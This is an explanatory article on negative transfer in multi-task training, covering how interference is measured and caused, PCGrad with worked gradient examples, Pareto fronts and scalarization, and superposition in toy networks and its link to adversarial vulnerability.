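# When training on many tasks at once makes a model less reliable on each: the evidence and the remedies

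## What it means for joint training to hurt a task

Multi-task learning means training one machine-learning model on several tasks at once. A task is anything that developers train and score separately. It can be a language, a translation direction such as English to French, a domain such as mathematics, or a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are multi-task models on a very large scale, because one set of parameters has to handle all of these. The tasks often help each other, but sometimes the model does worse on a task than a model trained on that task alone. Researchers call this negative transfer or destructive interference. Crawshaw's (2020) survey of the field, *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, attributes it to tasks with conflicting needs.

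### How one model learns many tasks, and why developers want it to

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the right answer. For each parameter, the gradient of the loss is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with new examples many thousands of times. When the examples come from several tasks, training adjusts the same parameters for all of them. The simplest way to balance the tasks is scalarization, which means training on a fixed weighted sum of their losses. In practice, developers often do this by drawing more examples from some tasks than from others.

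Training a language model takes several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), a comparison of ways to apply RL to several domains, treats pretraining as the source of a model's knowledge and the later stages as practice in using it. Developers mix tasks at every stage, so negative transfer can arise at any of them.

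*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) makes the classic case for mixing tasks. In one experiment, a small network predicted the steering direction of a simulated vehicle from a strip of road image 32 pixels wide. Caruana added eight more outputs, including the positions of the centre line and road edges. Steering error was 15–30% lower than in networks trained on the same images for steering alone. The outputs shared a hidden layer, an intermediate stage of the calculation, so the network could learn a feature useful for several outputs from several training signals. The advantage disappeared when Caruana shuffled the extra labels so that they no longer matched their images, so it had come from the information in the related tasks.

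Recent experiments still show gains like this. Across 220 training runs in *English is Not All You Need* (2026), adding translated data in even one other language to a model's later training typically improved results, including in English.

Caruana said explicitly that the purpose was to let one task learn from another, not to end up with fewer models. Today, having fewer models is a large part of the attraction. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, point out that it greatly simplifies serving users. In a small example from *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), a language model fine-tuned jointly on four text-extraction tasks did somewhat worse than separately fine-tuned versions, but one call to the model replaced four. A developer who makes this trade-off is knowingly accepting some negative transfer.

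### Measuring the harm

Whether joint training has hurt a task depends on the comparison. In *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018) formally define negative transfer for the case where data from one source should help with one target. It occurs when a learning algorithm has higher error on the target if trained with the source data than if trained without it. They warn against comparing with the best possible model for the target alone, because a difference between algorithms would then be mistaken for harm from the data.

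To tell whether joint training hurts a task, researchers compare the jointly trained model with a single-task baseline, which is a model trained on that task only. A claim of negative transfer means little unless the researchers state the baseline's size, data and compute.

Some researchers apply the definition strictly. *Teacher-guided multi-task learning for integrated plasma monitoring on EAST* (2026), a study of models that monitor a fusion experiment, records negative transfer if any task falls below its baseline. By this rule, all ten of the best conventionally trained joint models showed negative transfer. The same one of the four monitoring tasks fell below its baseline in all ten, while another beat its baseline in all ten. The rule catches losses that gains on other tasks would offset, but it doesn't account for the size of a loss, and because scores are noisy, a task can fall slightly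 below its baseline by chance.

A common measure of size is the interference score, which Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, defined as follows:

Interference score = (single-task loss − joint loss) ÷ single-task loss

Suppose a French-only model has a loss of 2.00 and a joint model has a loss of 2.10 on the same French test. The score is (2.00 − 2.10) ÷ 2.00 = −0.05, or −5%. Negative values mean interference and positive values mean benefit. The percentage refers to loss, so it does not mean the model gets 5% more answers wrong. Language model loss is usually measured in natural logarithms per token, and on that scale a rise of 0.10 means the model gives the correct token roughly a tenth less probability on average.

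### Four causes of the same score

A score of −5% could come from any of these:

- gradient conflict, where a step that improves one task makes another worse;
- capacity competition, where the tasks need more parameters or internal dimensions than the model has and so share them at a cost;
- data dilution, where a task gets worse only because it receives a smaller share of a fixed training budget;
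- poor tuning, where the learning rate (the size of each training step), the task weights or some other setting suits the joint model badly.

The right remedy depends on the cause, because a bigger model may not fix a bad learning rate, and a better way of combining gradients cannot supply missing French text.

Dilution is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a developer has enough compute to train on 100 billion tokens. A French-only model gets all 100 billion in French, while a French–Chinese model might get 50 billion in each language. If the joint model is worse at French, the missing 50 billion French tokens may be the whole explanation. To find out, a researcher can train the joint model on the full 100 billion tokens of French plus 100 billion tokens of Chinese. That run uses twice as much compute as the French-only one, so the researcher cannot match the same baseline on both data per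 task and total compute. Equal compute is the right comparison for a developer with a fixed budget who wants to know how much performance on each task suffers when the model covers more tasks, while equal data per task is right for finding out whether the tasks interfere with each other.

In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages and varied the share of English in two ways. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, performance on the other languages began to deteriorate once English took up more than about 40% of the data. When they instead kept 90 billion tokens for the other languages and added English on top, the loss on those languages hardly changed, even with English at 60%, so most of the apparent harm from English was dilution, the result of training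 on less data in the other languages.

Performance can still fall when each task keeps all its data. Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, trained a tiny model of 1.49 million parameters to correct informal spellings in up to twelve languages. Averaged over the ten languages on which the model was any use, its score fell about 40% from its peak with all twelve included, although each language kept its own data. With total data capped, the fall was about 52%. The first result does not rule out dilution, because every run was limited to 8,000 training steps, so twelve languages shared the steps that one language could have had to itself. Rahbar acknowledges that the design cannot separate reduced exposure from reduced capacity or from interference between the languages.

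Researchers test for capacity competition by holding the data constant and enlarging both the model and its baseline. Shaham and colleagues did this for English-to-Spanish translation, with 15 million Spanish sentence pairs making up a fifth of the training data. Interference was severe at 11 million and 44 million parameters but gone at 176 million, and at 705 million the other languages clearly helped. *ATLAS* (2025) separates capacity from data statistically, by fitting a formula for loss with one exponent for the capacity that each added language takes up and another for the data that each language needs. The fit showed a mild strain on capacity, partly offset by positive transfer.

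Whether joint training appears to help or hurt can depend on the size of the baseline. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, trained networks on image tasks such as depth estimation and edge detection. On average, a network trained on four tasks had a total loss 10.69% higher than four single-task networks, each the same size as the joint one. Its loss was 4.86% lower than that of four networks a quarter of its size, which together used as much computation as it did. Readers therefore need to know whether "equal size" means that each baseline matches the joint model or that all the baselines together do.

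Poor tuning can also make joint training appear to hurt a task. Xin and colleagues simulated the common practice of trying only three learning rates, each ten times the last. The results varied six to seven times as much with the choice of those three rates as with the random seed, the arbitrary starting point of a training run. Repeating a badly tuned run with new seeds can therefore make its result look more reliable than it is. Shaham and colleagues suspect that some earlier reports of severe interference in translation came from unsuitable settings, particularly a common rule for how heavily to sample the smaller languages. Caruana had already noticed that tasks reach their best performance at different times, so stopping joint training at a single moment can leave some undertrained and others overtrained. For a fair comparison, the joint model and the baseline need equally thorough searches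 for good settings.

The remaining cause, gradient conflict, is a likely explanation when a joint model is large enough, has full data for every task and careful tuning, and still does worse than its baselines. Researchers can also test for it by measuring the gradients directly, or by changing how training combines them while keeping the model, data and compute the same. A conflict at one training step does not prove that the finished model will be worse. The causes probably overlap in practice, since tasks that share a model with little spare capacity have fewer ways to avoid interfering with each other.

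### Trade-offs and the Pareto front

Even a well-trained joint model may have to get worse at one task to get better at another. Imagine three models that translate from English. Model A has a loss of 2.0 on French and 3.0 on Chinese, model B has 2.2 and 2.7, and model C has 2.3 and 3.1. A dominates C, meaning that A is better on both languages, so there is no reason to choose C. Neither A nor B dominates the other. If no other achievable model dominates them either, A and B lie on the Pareto front, the set of models that cannot improve on one task without getting worse on another.

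Scalarization means choosing a point on the front. With equal weights, B is better, at 2.45 against 2.50 for A. With 90% of the weight on French, A is better, at 2.10 against 2.25. B's weaker French therefore reflects a preference about how to weight the languages, whereas C's is a defect that better training could remove. The front can also move. Xin and colleagues found that larger models improved all the available trade-offs. In their French–Romanian experiment, where Romanian had only about 610,000 training examples, the trade-off on test data disappeared, and one region of weightings was best for both languages.

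### Why an average can hide lost reliability

Reliability means how consistently a model succeeds on each task and each input, which an average score does not capture. Suppose a mathematics model solves 80 of 100 problems both before and after joint training. It may now fail ten problems it used to solve, offset by ten new successes. The model is then worse for anyone who relied on it for the first ten.

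*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on updating image classifiers, calls a case a negative flip if the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong, and a positive flip if the reverse happens. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of test cases, here 10%. In language-model updates, *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips where the overall improvement was smaller. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that in extreme cases negative flips can include examples that the old model classified with high confidence.

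*To Mix or To Merge* compares a model given RL on mathematics alone with one given RL on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use together. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the joint model averaged 73.4% and the mathematics-only model 70.4%. With 64 attempts at each problem, the joint model did better on 12 problems, worse on 9 and the same on 9. The success rate fell from 91% to 70% on one problem and from 81% to 58% on another. These falls are about three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to sampling luck, though changes of one or two points are noise. But two runs of the same mathematics-only recipe would also differ on some problems. Without a second such run for comparison, we can't tell how much of the change came from training on the other domains.

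Some losses don't show up on ordinary benchmarks. The same researchers asked each model to judge whether its own reasoning supported a correct answer. The jointly trained model scored 58.1 on average, against 82.3 for a model made by merging separately trained specialists, although the two models scored similarly on ordinary benchmarks.

The evidence comes in five kinds. Theory and toy models can show exactly why interference happens in a simple system, but not how much it matters in a large one. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, though mostly in models far smaller than the leading ones. Reports on released models describe training at realistic scale, usually without a matched single-task baseline. Safety measurements can locate failures, for instance in a particular language, but cannot by themselves show that joint training caused them. Trials of remedies show whether a fix works,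 which is weaker evidence about the cause, because a fix that adds parameters may help for that reason alone.

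## Theory: how a training step for one task changes another

When training takes a step to improve task A, the effect on task B depends on how the two tasks' gradients align. For a small step, a short calculation gives the size of the effect.

### The first-order rule

Because the gradient gives the slope of a task's loss for each parameter, a slight change to the parameters changes the loss by roughly the gradient times the change, added up over all parameters. A step of size s for task A subtracts s times A's gradient from the parameters. Putting that change into the sum for task B gives:

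Change in B's loss ≈ −s × (A's gradient · B's gradient)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. *Recon* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) derives the rule as a first-order approximation, so its error shrinks faster than the step does. A step for A also lowers B's loss if the inner product is positive, and raises it if the inner product is negative. In the negative case, a step of the same size for B would raise A's loss by the same amount.

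Long gradients give large inner products, so researchers usually divide by the lengths to get the cosine similarity:

Cosine similarity = (A's gradient · B's gradient) ÷ (length of A's gradient × length of B's gradient)

The cosine similarity between two tasks' gradients ranges from 1, when they point the same way, through 0, when they are perpendicular, to −1, when they point in opposite directions. Gradient conflict means that this similarity is negative.

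A measured conflict may come from the data rather than the tasks. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) tests this on models that predict properties of molecules. When every molecule had labels for every task, gradient similarity had a correlation of 0.94 with an independent measure of how the tasks were related. The correlation weakened as the tasks shared fewer molecules. The same caution applies to language models, which usually learn French and Chinese from different texts.

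Now take a model with only two parameters. At some point in training, A's gradient is (3, 0) and B's is (−1, 1). The inner product is 3 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −3 and the cosine similarity is −0.71, so the tasks conflict. Joint training with equal weights follows the sum of the gradients, (2, 1). With a step size of 0.1, the first parameter falls by 0.2 and the second by 0.1. The losses change as follows:

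- A: 3 × (−0.2) + 0 × (−0.1) = −0.6
- B: (−1) × (−0.2) + 1 × (−0.1) = +0.1

The total loss falls by 0.5, but B's loss rises because B's gradient is both opposed to A's and shorter. If the two gradients had equal lengths, the joint step would lower both losses unless the gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions.

### PCGrad: removing the conflicting part

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed changing the gradients before adding them. Their algorithm, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), leaves two gradients alone if their cosine similarity is zero or positive. If they conflict, it removes from each one the part that points against the other:

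New A = A − (A · B ÷ squared length of B) × B

The same formula with the letters swapped gives the new B. On the numbers above:

1. The inner product is −3, so PCGrad makes a correction.
2. The squared length of B is 2, and −3 ÷ 2 = −1.5. A becomes (3, 0) + 1.5 × (−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5).
3. The squared length of A is 9, and −3 ÷ 9 = −1/3. B becomes (−1, 1) + 1/3 × (3, 0) = (0, 1).
4. The new sum is (1.5, 2.5). A step of 0.1 changes A's loss by 3 × (−0.15) = −0.45 and B's by (−1) × (−0.15) + 1 × (−0.25) = −0.1.

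Both losses now fall. The new gradient for A is perpendicular to the original gradient for B, so A's share of the step has no first-order effect on B's loss. The same holds for B's share and A's loss. Task A's loss falls by a quarter less than it did before.

The total falls by 0.55, slightly more than the 0.5 from ordinary training, but only because the PCGrad step is 30% longer. For steps of equal length, using the plain sum of the task gradients lowers the total fastest to first order, because that sum is the gradient of the total.

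With more than two tasks, PCGrad corrects each gradient against all the others in random order. Removing a conflict with one task can bring back a conflict with another, so the two-task guarantee does not carry over.

Yu and colleagues proved that, for two tasks with convex losses, PCGrad with small enough steps reaches either the lowest joint loss or a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so a straight line between two points on its surface never passes below the surface. When the gradients are exactly opposed, PCGrad removes both completely and stops. If B's gradient were (−1, 0), for example, ordinary training would still move along (2, 0), but PCGrad would not move at all. Yu and colleagues expect this to be rare in practice because training estimates gradients from small random batches, and the noise makes exact opposition unlikely. *Deconstructing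 Multi-Task Active Learning* (2026) points out that ordinary training can stall at the same place if the task weights make the gradients cancel. In this example, the weights would have to be 1/4 on A and 3/4 on B.

### When conflict does harm

Yu and colleagues argue that opposed gradients do damage when one is much larger than the other and the loss also has high curvature. They do not think the conflict is harmful by itself, because the averaged gradient is still the right direction for the joint loss.

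The first-order rule assumes that each loss has a constant slope, so it leaves out a correction of roughly half the curvature times the squared distance moved. The ordinary step in the worked example moved a squared distance of 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. Suppose that both losses have a curvature of 20 in that direction. The correction is then 0.5 × 20 × 0.05 = 0.5 for each task. A's loss falls by 0.1 instead of 0.6, B's rises by 0.6 instead of 0.1, and the total rises by 0.5 instead of falling by 0.5. When curvature is high, the first-order rule overstates the gain on the task whose large gradient dominates the step and understates the damage to the other.

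A second theorem gives conditions under which one PCGrad step leaves the joint loss no higher than one ordinary step would. It uses a measure of how similar the gradients are in size:

Magnitude similarity = 2 × length of A × length of B ÷ (squared length of A + squared length of B)

The magnitude similarity is 1 when the two gradients have equal lengths and approaches 0 as their lengths diverge. The theorem requires the cosine similarity to be at or below minus this number. In the worked example the magnitude similarity is 0.77, so a cosine of −0.71 is slightly too high to meet the condition.

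The theorem also requires high curvature and a large step size, at least 2 divided by a lower bound on the curvature along the joint gradient. An inequality in the same proof implies that an ordinary step of that size does not lower the joint loss. The theorem therefore covers cases where ordinary training already overshoots, which a lower learning rate might also fix.

Yu and colleagues looked for the three conditions in real networks by training a simulated robot on two tasks, reaching for a target and pressing a button. Curvature was positive and rose throughout training. Most of the conflicts met the theorem's condition on angle and size until PCGrad began to solve the second task, after which fewer did. These results fit their explanation but come from only one pair of tasks.

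### Why conflict need not lower final performance

The gradients in the worked example could come from a model with parameters x and y and these losses:

- A's loss = ½x²
- B's loss = ½(y − x)²

At x = 3 and y = 4, the gradients for A and B are (3, 0) and (−1, 1). Both losses are zero at x = y = 0, so a single model can do both tasks perfectly. Under ordinary joint training with a step size of 0.1, B's loss starts at 0.50, rises to 0.72 over four steps, and is back below its starting value after twelve. After 100 steps, both losses are below 0.002. The cosine similarity between the gradients is −0.71 at every step. The conflict delayed B's progress but did not stop the model from learning both tasks, because the same parameters suit both.

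If two tasks need different parameters, their gradients will inevitably conflict at the end of training. At the minimum of the joint loss, the two gradients add up to zero, so they are either both zero or exactly opposite. Strong conflict can therefore mean that training has reached the best available compromise.

In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) trained networks to classify 40 attributes of faces. Conflicts between tasks became more common towards the end of training, but the loss kept falling and the finished model was not harmed. Models with many conflicts early in training tended to perform poorly. In other image experiments, the frequency of conflict depended heavily on the learning rate and much less on model size. Since model size affected whether joint training helped or hurt, counting conflicts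 would have been a poor way to predict negative transfer.

The first-order rule also describes only the loss it is applied to, normally the training loss, and models with similar training loss can perform differently on new data. In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) trained networks on image-classification tasks with different sets of companion tasks. More conflict was associated with several signs of worse optimization, such as a more sharply curved loss surface, but had almost no correlation with test accuracy. Fish classification was most accurate when trained with the tasks that conflicted with it most. Where joint training helped or hurt test performance, the difference appeared early, between models with similar training loss, so conflict that merely stops a task from reaching a low training loss cannot explain it.

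Gradients from different tasks may conflict little in large language models. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured gradients while pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on six languages. The cosine similarity between the languages' gradients seldom fell below −0.1. In a 750-million-parameter model trained on six kinds of English text, the similarity between gradients was mostly positive. By the first-order rule, a step for one of these languages or domains then does little immediate damage to the others, so PCGrad has little to correct. Controlled experiments are needed to show whether PCGrad and similar methods improve finished models.

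### What a weighted sum of losses can reach

The other theoretical question is where joint training can end up. If scalarization gives every task a positive weight, any model that minimizes the weighted sum of the losses lies on the Pareto front. If it did not, some other model would be at least as good on every task and better on at least one, so that model would have a lower weighted sum.

This guarantee holds only if every weight is positive. If any weight is zero, the guarantee is only that no other model is better on every task at once (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026, *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*). For example, if all the weight is on French, two models with the same French loss tie, even if one is much worse at Chinese.

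Conversely, when the losses are convex, every point on the Pareto front minimizes their weighted sum for some nonnegative weights. Xin and colleagues conclude that in this case no multi-task algorithm can beat training to convergence with well-chosen weights.

Choosing those weights can still be hard. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) gives an example in which the front is a straight line. Every point on the line ties for the minimum at one exact weighting, but at any other weighting the minimum is at one end. A developer who adjusts the weights a little at a time could easily miss all the points between the ends.

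Without convexity, some points may be out of reach of any weights. Suppose that a developer can train only three models, with these losses:

| Model | French loss | Chinese loss | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-leaning | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Chinese-leaning | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Balanced | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Neither of the other models dominates the balanced one, so it is on the Pareto front. Its weighted sum is 2.6 for any weights that add up to 1. The lower of the other two models' sums is never above 2.5, so scalarization never selects the balanced model, which lies in a dent in the front.

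Chebyshev scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted gap between a task's loss and the best loss achievable on that task alone, can find the balanced model. If the best loss is 2.0 for both languages, the largest gap is 1.0 for each of the leaning models and 0.6 for the balanced one. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) notes that this method can reach the non-convex parts of a front, which a weighted sum cannot.

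Neural networks are not convex in their parameters, so the converse does not cover them. The first guarantee still holds, but only for the true minimum of the weighted sum, which gradient descent may not reach. Non-convexity in the parameters does not always make the front non-convex. De Weer and colleagues' condition concerns the set of achievable losses, and *SURF* (2026) describes non-convex problems that have an equivalent convex form, for which varying the weights still reaches the whole front.

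Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, worked out when dents appear in the front for a linear network with one shared hidden layer and a separate output for each task. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, all the tasks can reach their best training loss at once. The front is then a single point, which scalarization reaches easily.

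When a network has fewer units than tasks, the tasks compete. Hu and colleagues analysed the two extremes, a single unit and one unit fewer than the number of tasks. In both cases, the achievable losses form several curved surfaces, and a balanced optimum can lie in a valley where the surfaces meet, which no weighting of the task losses can reach. For the single-unit network, weightings can reach the whole Pareto front if the signs of some tasks' best predictions can be flipped so that no two tasks are negatively correlated. Otherwise, under mild technical assumptions, they miss part of it. If the best predictions were random, the chance of meeting the sign-flipping condition would shrink exponentially as tasks were added.

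They also tested this on real data, using a model with a single hidden unit to predict three torques in a robot-arm dataset. Across 100,000 random task weightings, the solutions clustered near the corners and edges of the Pareto front, where one or two tasks do well at the expense of the rest. Two versions of an algorithm that recalculates the weights at every step found balanced solutions in the middle.

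This proves that scalarization can fail in linear networks where all tasks share the same inputs, but not that it does in large models. Royer and colleagues acknowledge this theoretical limit but did not find it to be a problem in their experiments. *AutoScale* (2025) treats the many training runs needed to find good weights as the main open difficulty.

Hu and colleagues also suggest a way around the dents: train two models and choose between them at random for each input. In the example above, choosing evenly between the two leaning models gives an expected loss of 2.5 on both languages, which is better than the balanced model's 2.6. But each French request would go at random to a model with a French loss of either 2.0 or 3.0, so a user who needs consistent French would get a less reliable system.

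## Theory and toy models: fitting more into a network of fixed size

In Hu and colleagues' linear networks, tasks could compete only if they outnumbered the units of the shared layer. In a nonlinear network, a layer can store more features than it has dimensions, as long as few of them are active at once. Researchers call this superposition. But the stored features overlap, so reading one can pick up traces of others.

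A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". A layer outputs a list of numbers, and each entry in the list is one dimension. In the simplest picture, each feature has its own direction in the space of possible outputs. The layer's output is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. A later layer reads a feature by taking the inner product of that output with the feature's direction.

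### Two, three and five features in a plane

In a layer with two dimensions, where every feature is an arrow of length 1, two features can be at right angles. Their inner product is then 0, so reading one never picks up the other.

Three evenly spaced features are 120° apart, and each pair has an inner product of −0.5. If only one is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Networks often include a step called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Here it turns the readings into 1, 0 and 0, which are the features' true strengths.

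This works only while one feature is active at a time. If two are active at strength 1, each reads as 0.5. If all three are equally active, the arrows cancel out and the layer outputs zero, as it does when none are active. No later calculation can then tell these two cases apart, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

Among five evenly spaced features, neighbours have an inner product of 0.31 and the other pairs −0.81. One active feature gives readings of 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings but not the two false readings of 0.31. The network can remove those by subtracting 0.31 from every reading before the ReLU, but this lowers the true reading to 0.69 and erases any feature with a strength below 0.31.

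For d features of length 1 in m dimensions, the total overlap, measured as the sum of squared inner products between different features with each pair counted twice, is at least d(d − m)/m. For five features in a plane, the minimum is 7.5. Even spacing achieves this, so no other arrangement would reduce the total overlap.

Larger layers have far more room. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, a language model that chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096 dimensions. Even random directions in that many dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.016. Overlaps that small do little harm unless many of them add up.

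Whether features should share a dimension depends on how often they are active together. Suppose two features compete for one dimension, and each is independently active, at strength 1, with probability p. If the network stores one and ignores the other, the expected squared error is p. If it stores them in opposite directions, it makes an error only when both are active, and the expected squared error is 2p². Sharing therefore cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002 when p is 1%, but increases it when p is above one half.

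### What small networks do when they run out of room

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The loss was the squared error, with more weight on some features than others.

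The network had two dimensions in which to store five features. When every feature was always active, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. A feature could therefore get its own dimension, share one or be dropped. If the same happens in joint training, a task with a low weight could lose some of its features while a more heavily weighted task keeps its own intact.

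The arrangement also depended on which features occurred together. Features that always coincided tended to be at right angles, or side by side if there was no room, and they merged into one when space was tightest. Features that never coincided tended to point in opposite directions. By analogy, features specific to French and to Chinese could overlap with little interference in a model that mostly reads one language at a time, but translating between the two needs both sets at once. Elhage and colleagues used only artificial features, so applying their result to languages is a guess.

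They also tested how much a deliberately chosen change to the input, at most a tenth of the average input's size, could damage the output. As superposition formed, this adversarial vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a network without superposition, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Ordinary inputs activate few features, so the small overlaps between features seldom add up, but a worst-case input can combine many overlaps into a large error.

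Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how far superposition explains the vulnerability of real networks, since other good theories do not involve it.

### Later tests of overlap and robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether changing superposition affects a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples, and the reverse. They compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and increased superposition by making the features rarer. Vulnerability rose, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs, so that each overlapped with only one other. They then used adversarial training, which trains networks on deliberately perturbed inputs, and superposition fell. These networks were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict, which suggests that the arrangement of the features matters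 as well as their number.

Making a model more robust may leave it representing fewer features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that adversarially trained toy models dropped more features than ordinary ones, and that the dropped features overlapped more on average than those the models kept.

Evidence from realistic networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, with different amounts of adversarial training. They estimated superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's output from a long list of features with few active at once. The autoencoder rebuilt the outputs of the more robust versions more accurately, which suggests less superposition. But they had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not test whether it makes such networks vulnerable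 to adversarial attack.

Stevinson and colleagues controlled the overlap by changing the width of a layer. Their synthetic networks had to identify which of several classes had the most evidence. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the class directions were at right angles and all 1,000 attempts to mislead the network failed. When they kept the width fixed and added classes, accuracy under attack fell steadily. This is the closest of these experiments to adding tasks, although the classes were alternative answers to one question rather than separate skills.

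They also put a narrow layer into vision transformers, a more realistic kind of image classifier. With ten classes and two dimensions, the overlap between class directions predicted how a misleading change to the image would affect the other classes (correlation 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. Networks without a narrow layer showed the same trend when weight decay, a common training setting, reduced the number of dimensions they effectively used.

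The correlations show that overlap shapes the errors, but they don't show that it makes errors more common. Shi and colleagues note in their survey that the transformers' robustness stayed low and roughly flat as the layer narrowed. Stevinson and colleagues say their experiments establish that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. They think it may be the main cause where capacity is short and matter less elsewhere.

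Some results suggest that superposition is not always the cause of adversarial vulnerability. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial training to image classifiers of various sizes and estimated how many features they used. The number rose on two-class problems, at most doubling, and fell by up to 60% on ten-class problems. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. If superposition were always the cause, adversarial training should have reduced it in every case. Their measure and the one Gorton and Lewis used both depend on sparse autoencoders but measure different things, so neither result refutes the other.

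### When tasks can reuse the same information

Overlap is less of a problem if tasks need the same features. Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, makes this precise by treating the shared layer as a channel that carries at most C bits of information about each input. Khan proves that:

Information about each task's answer, added up over the tasks ≤ C + redundancy

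Redundancy measures how much the answers have in common. It is the number of bits needed to state each answer separately, minus the number needed to state them all together. Suppose that a model must answer three yes-or-no questions about the same text, and yes and no are equally likely for each. Each answer is worth one bit, so the model needs three bits of information in total:

| How the answers are related | Redundancy | Capacity needed |
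|---|---|---|
| All three always agree | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Two always agree, the third is independent | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| All three are independent | 0 bits | 3 bits |

Suppose a layer must supply one-bit answers to three tasks. If the answers always agree, one stored bit is enough for all three. If they are independent and the layer carries only one bit, the tasks get at most a third of a bit each on average, whatever the training method. In general, to supply b bits to each of T tasks, the layer needs a capacity of at least T × b minus the redundancy among the answers. Unrelated tasks have no redundancy, so the required capacity grows in proportion to their number.

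The bound applies when a model has to read all the answers from one representation of an input. A chatbot usually handles one request at a time and can use the whole layer for it. Khan also proves a version for this case, where capacity and redundancy can both depend on the task. Neither version limits how many skills the parameters can store, so the result does not imply that a language model must get worse at French when it learns chemistry.

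Khan also asks when it helps to split the tasks into groups, each with its own representation. When total capacity is fixed and fully used in both cases, splitting helps only if it removes more interference than it loses in redundancy between groups.

In one test, a small language model, BERT, learned to detect twelve emotions in text. With one small set of added parameters shared across all twelve, it scored 0.708, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dividing the same capacity among groups of similar emotions raised the score to 0.821. But a shared set with four times the capacity scored only 0.682, so lack of capacity cannot fully explain why sharing did badly. Khan acknowledges that the theory leaves out training dynamics and cases where tasks supply complementary information.

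### Why languages may need little extra room

A text and its translation mean nearly the same thing, so there should be a great deal of redundancy across languages. Yet a model of fixed size often performs worse on each language when it is trained on more of them, an effect known as the curse of multilinguality. In *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked whether a lack of dimensions makes this unavoidable.

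They studied embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents words or texts. Their theorem says that the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages, so each doubling adds roughly the same number of dimensions. It requires three things of the embeddings:

- All languages share one set of concepts, and the similarities between concepts have the same ranking in every language.
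- Every text is closer to its translations than to any text with a different meaning, in any language.
- Different points stay at least a fixed angle apart, however many languages there are.

The proof builds such a space by joining two lists of numbers, one for the concept and one for the language. If both have length 1, the similarity of two embeddings is the average of their concept similarity and their language similarity. Suppose that "dog" and "cat" have a concept similarity of 0.7, and that English and German have a language similarity of 0.8. Then the similarities are:

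- "dog" and "Hund" (German for dog): (1 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.90
- "dog" and "cat": (0.7 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.85
- "dog" and "Katze" (German for cat): (0.7 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.75

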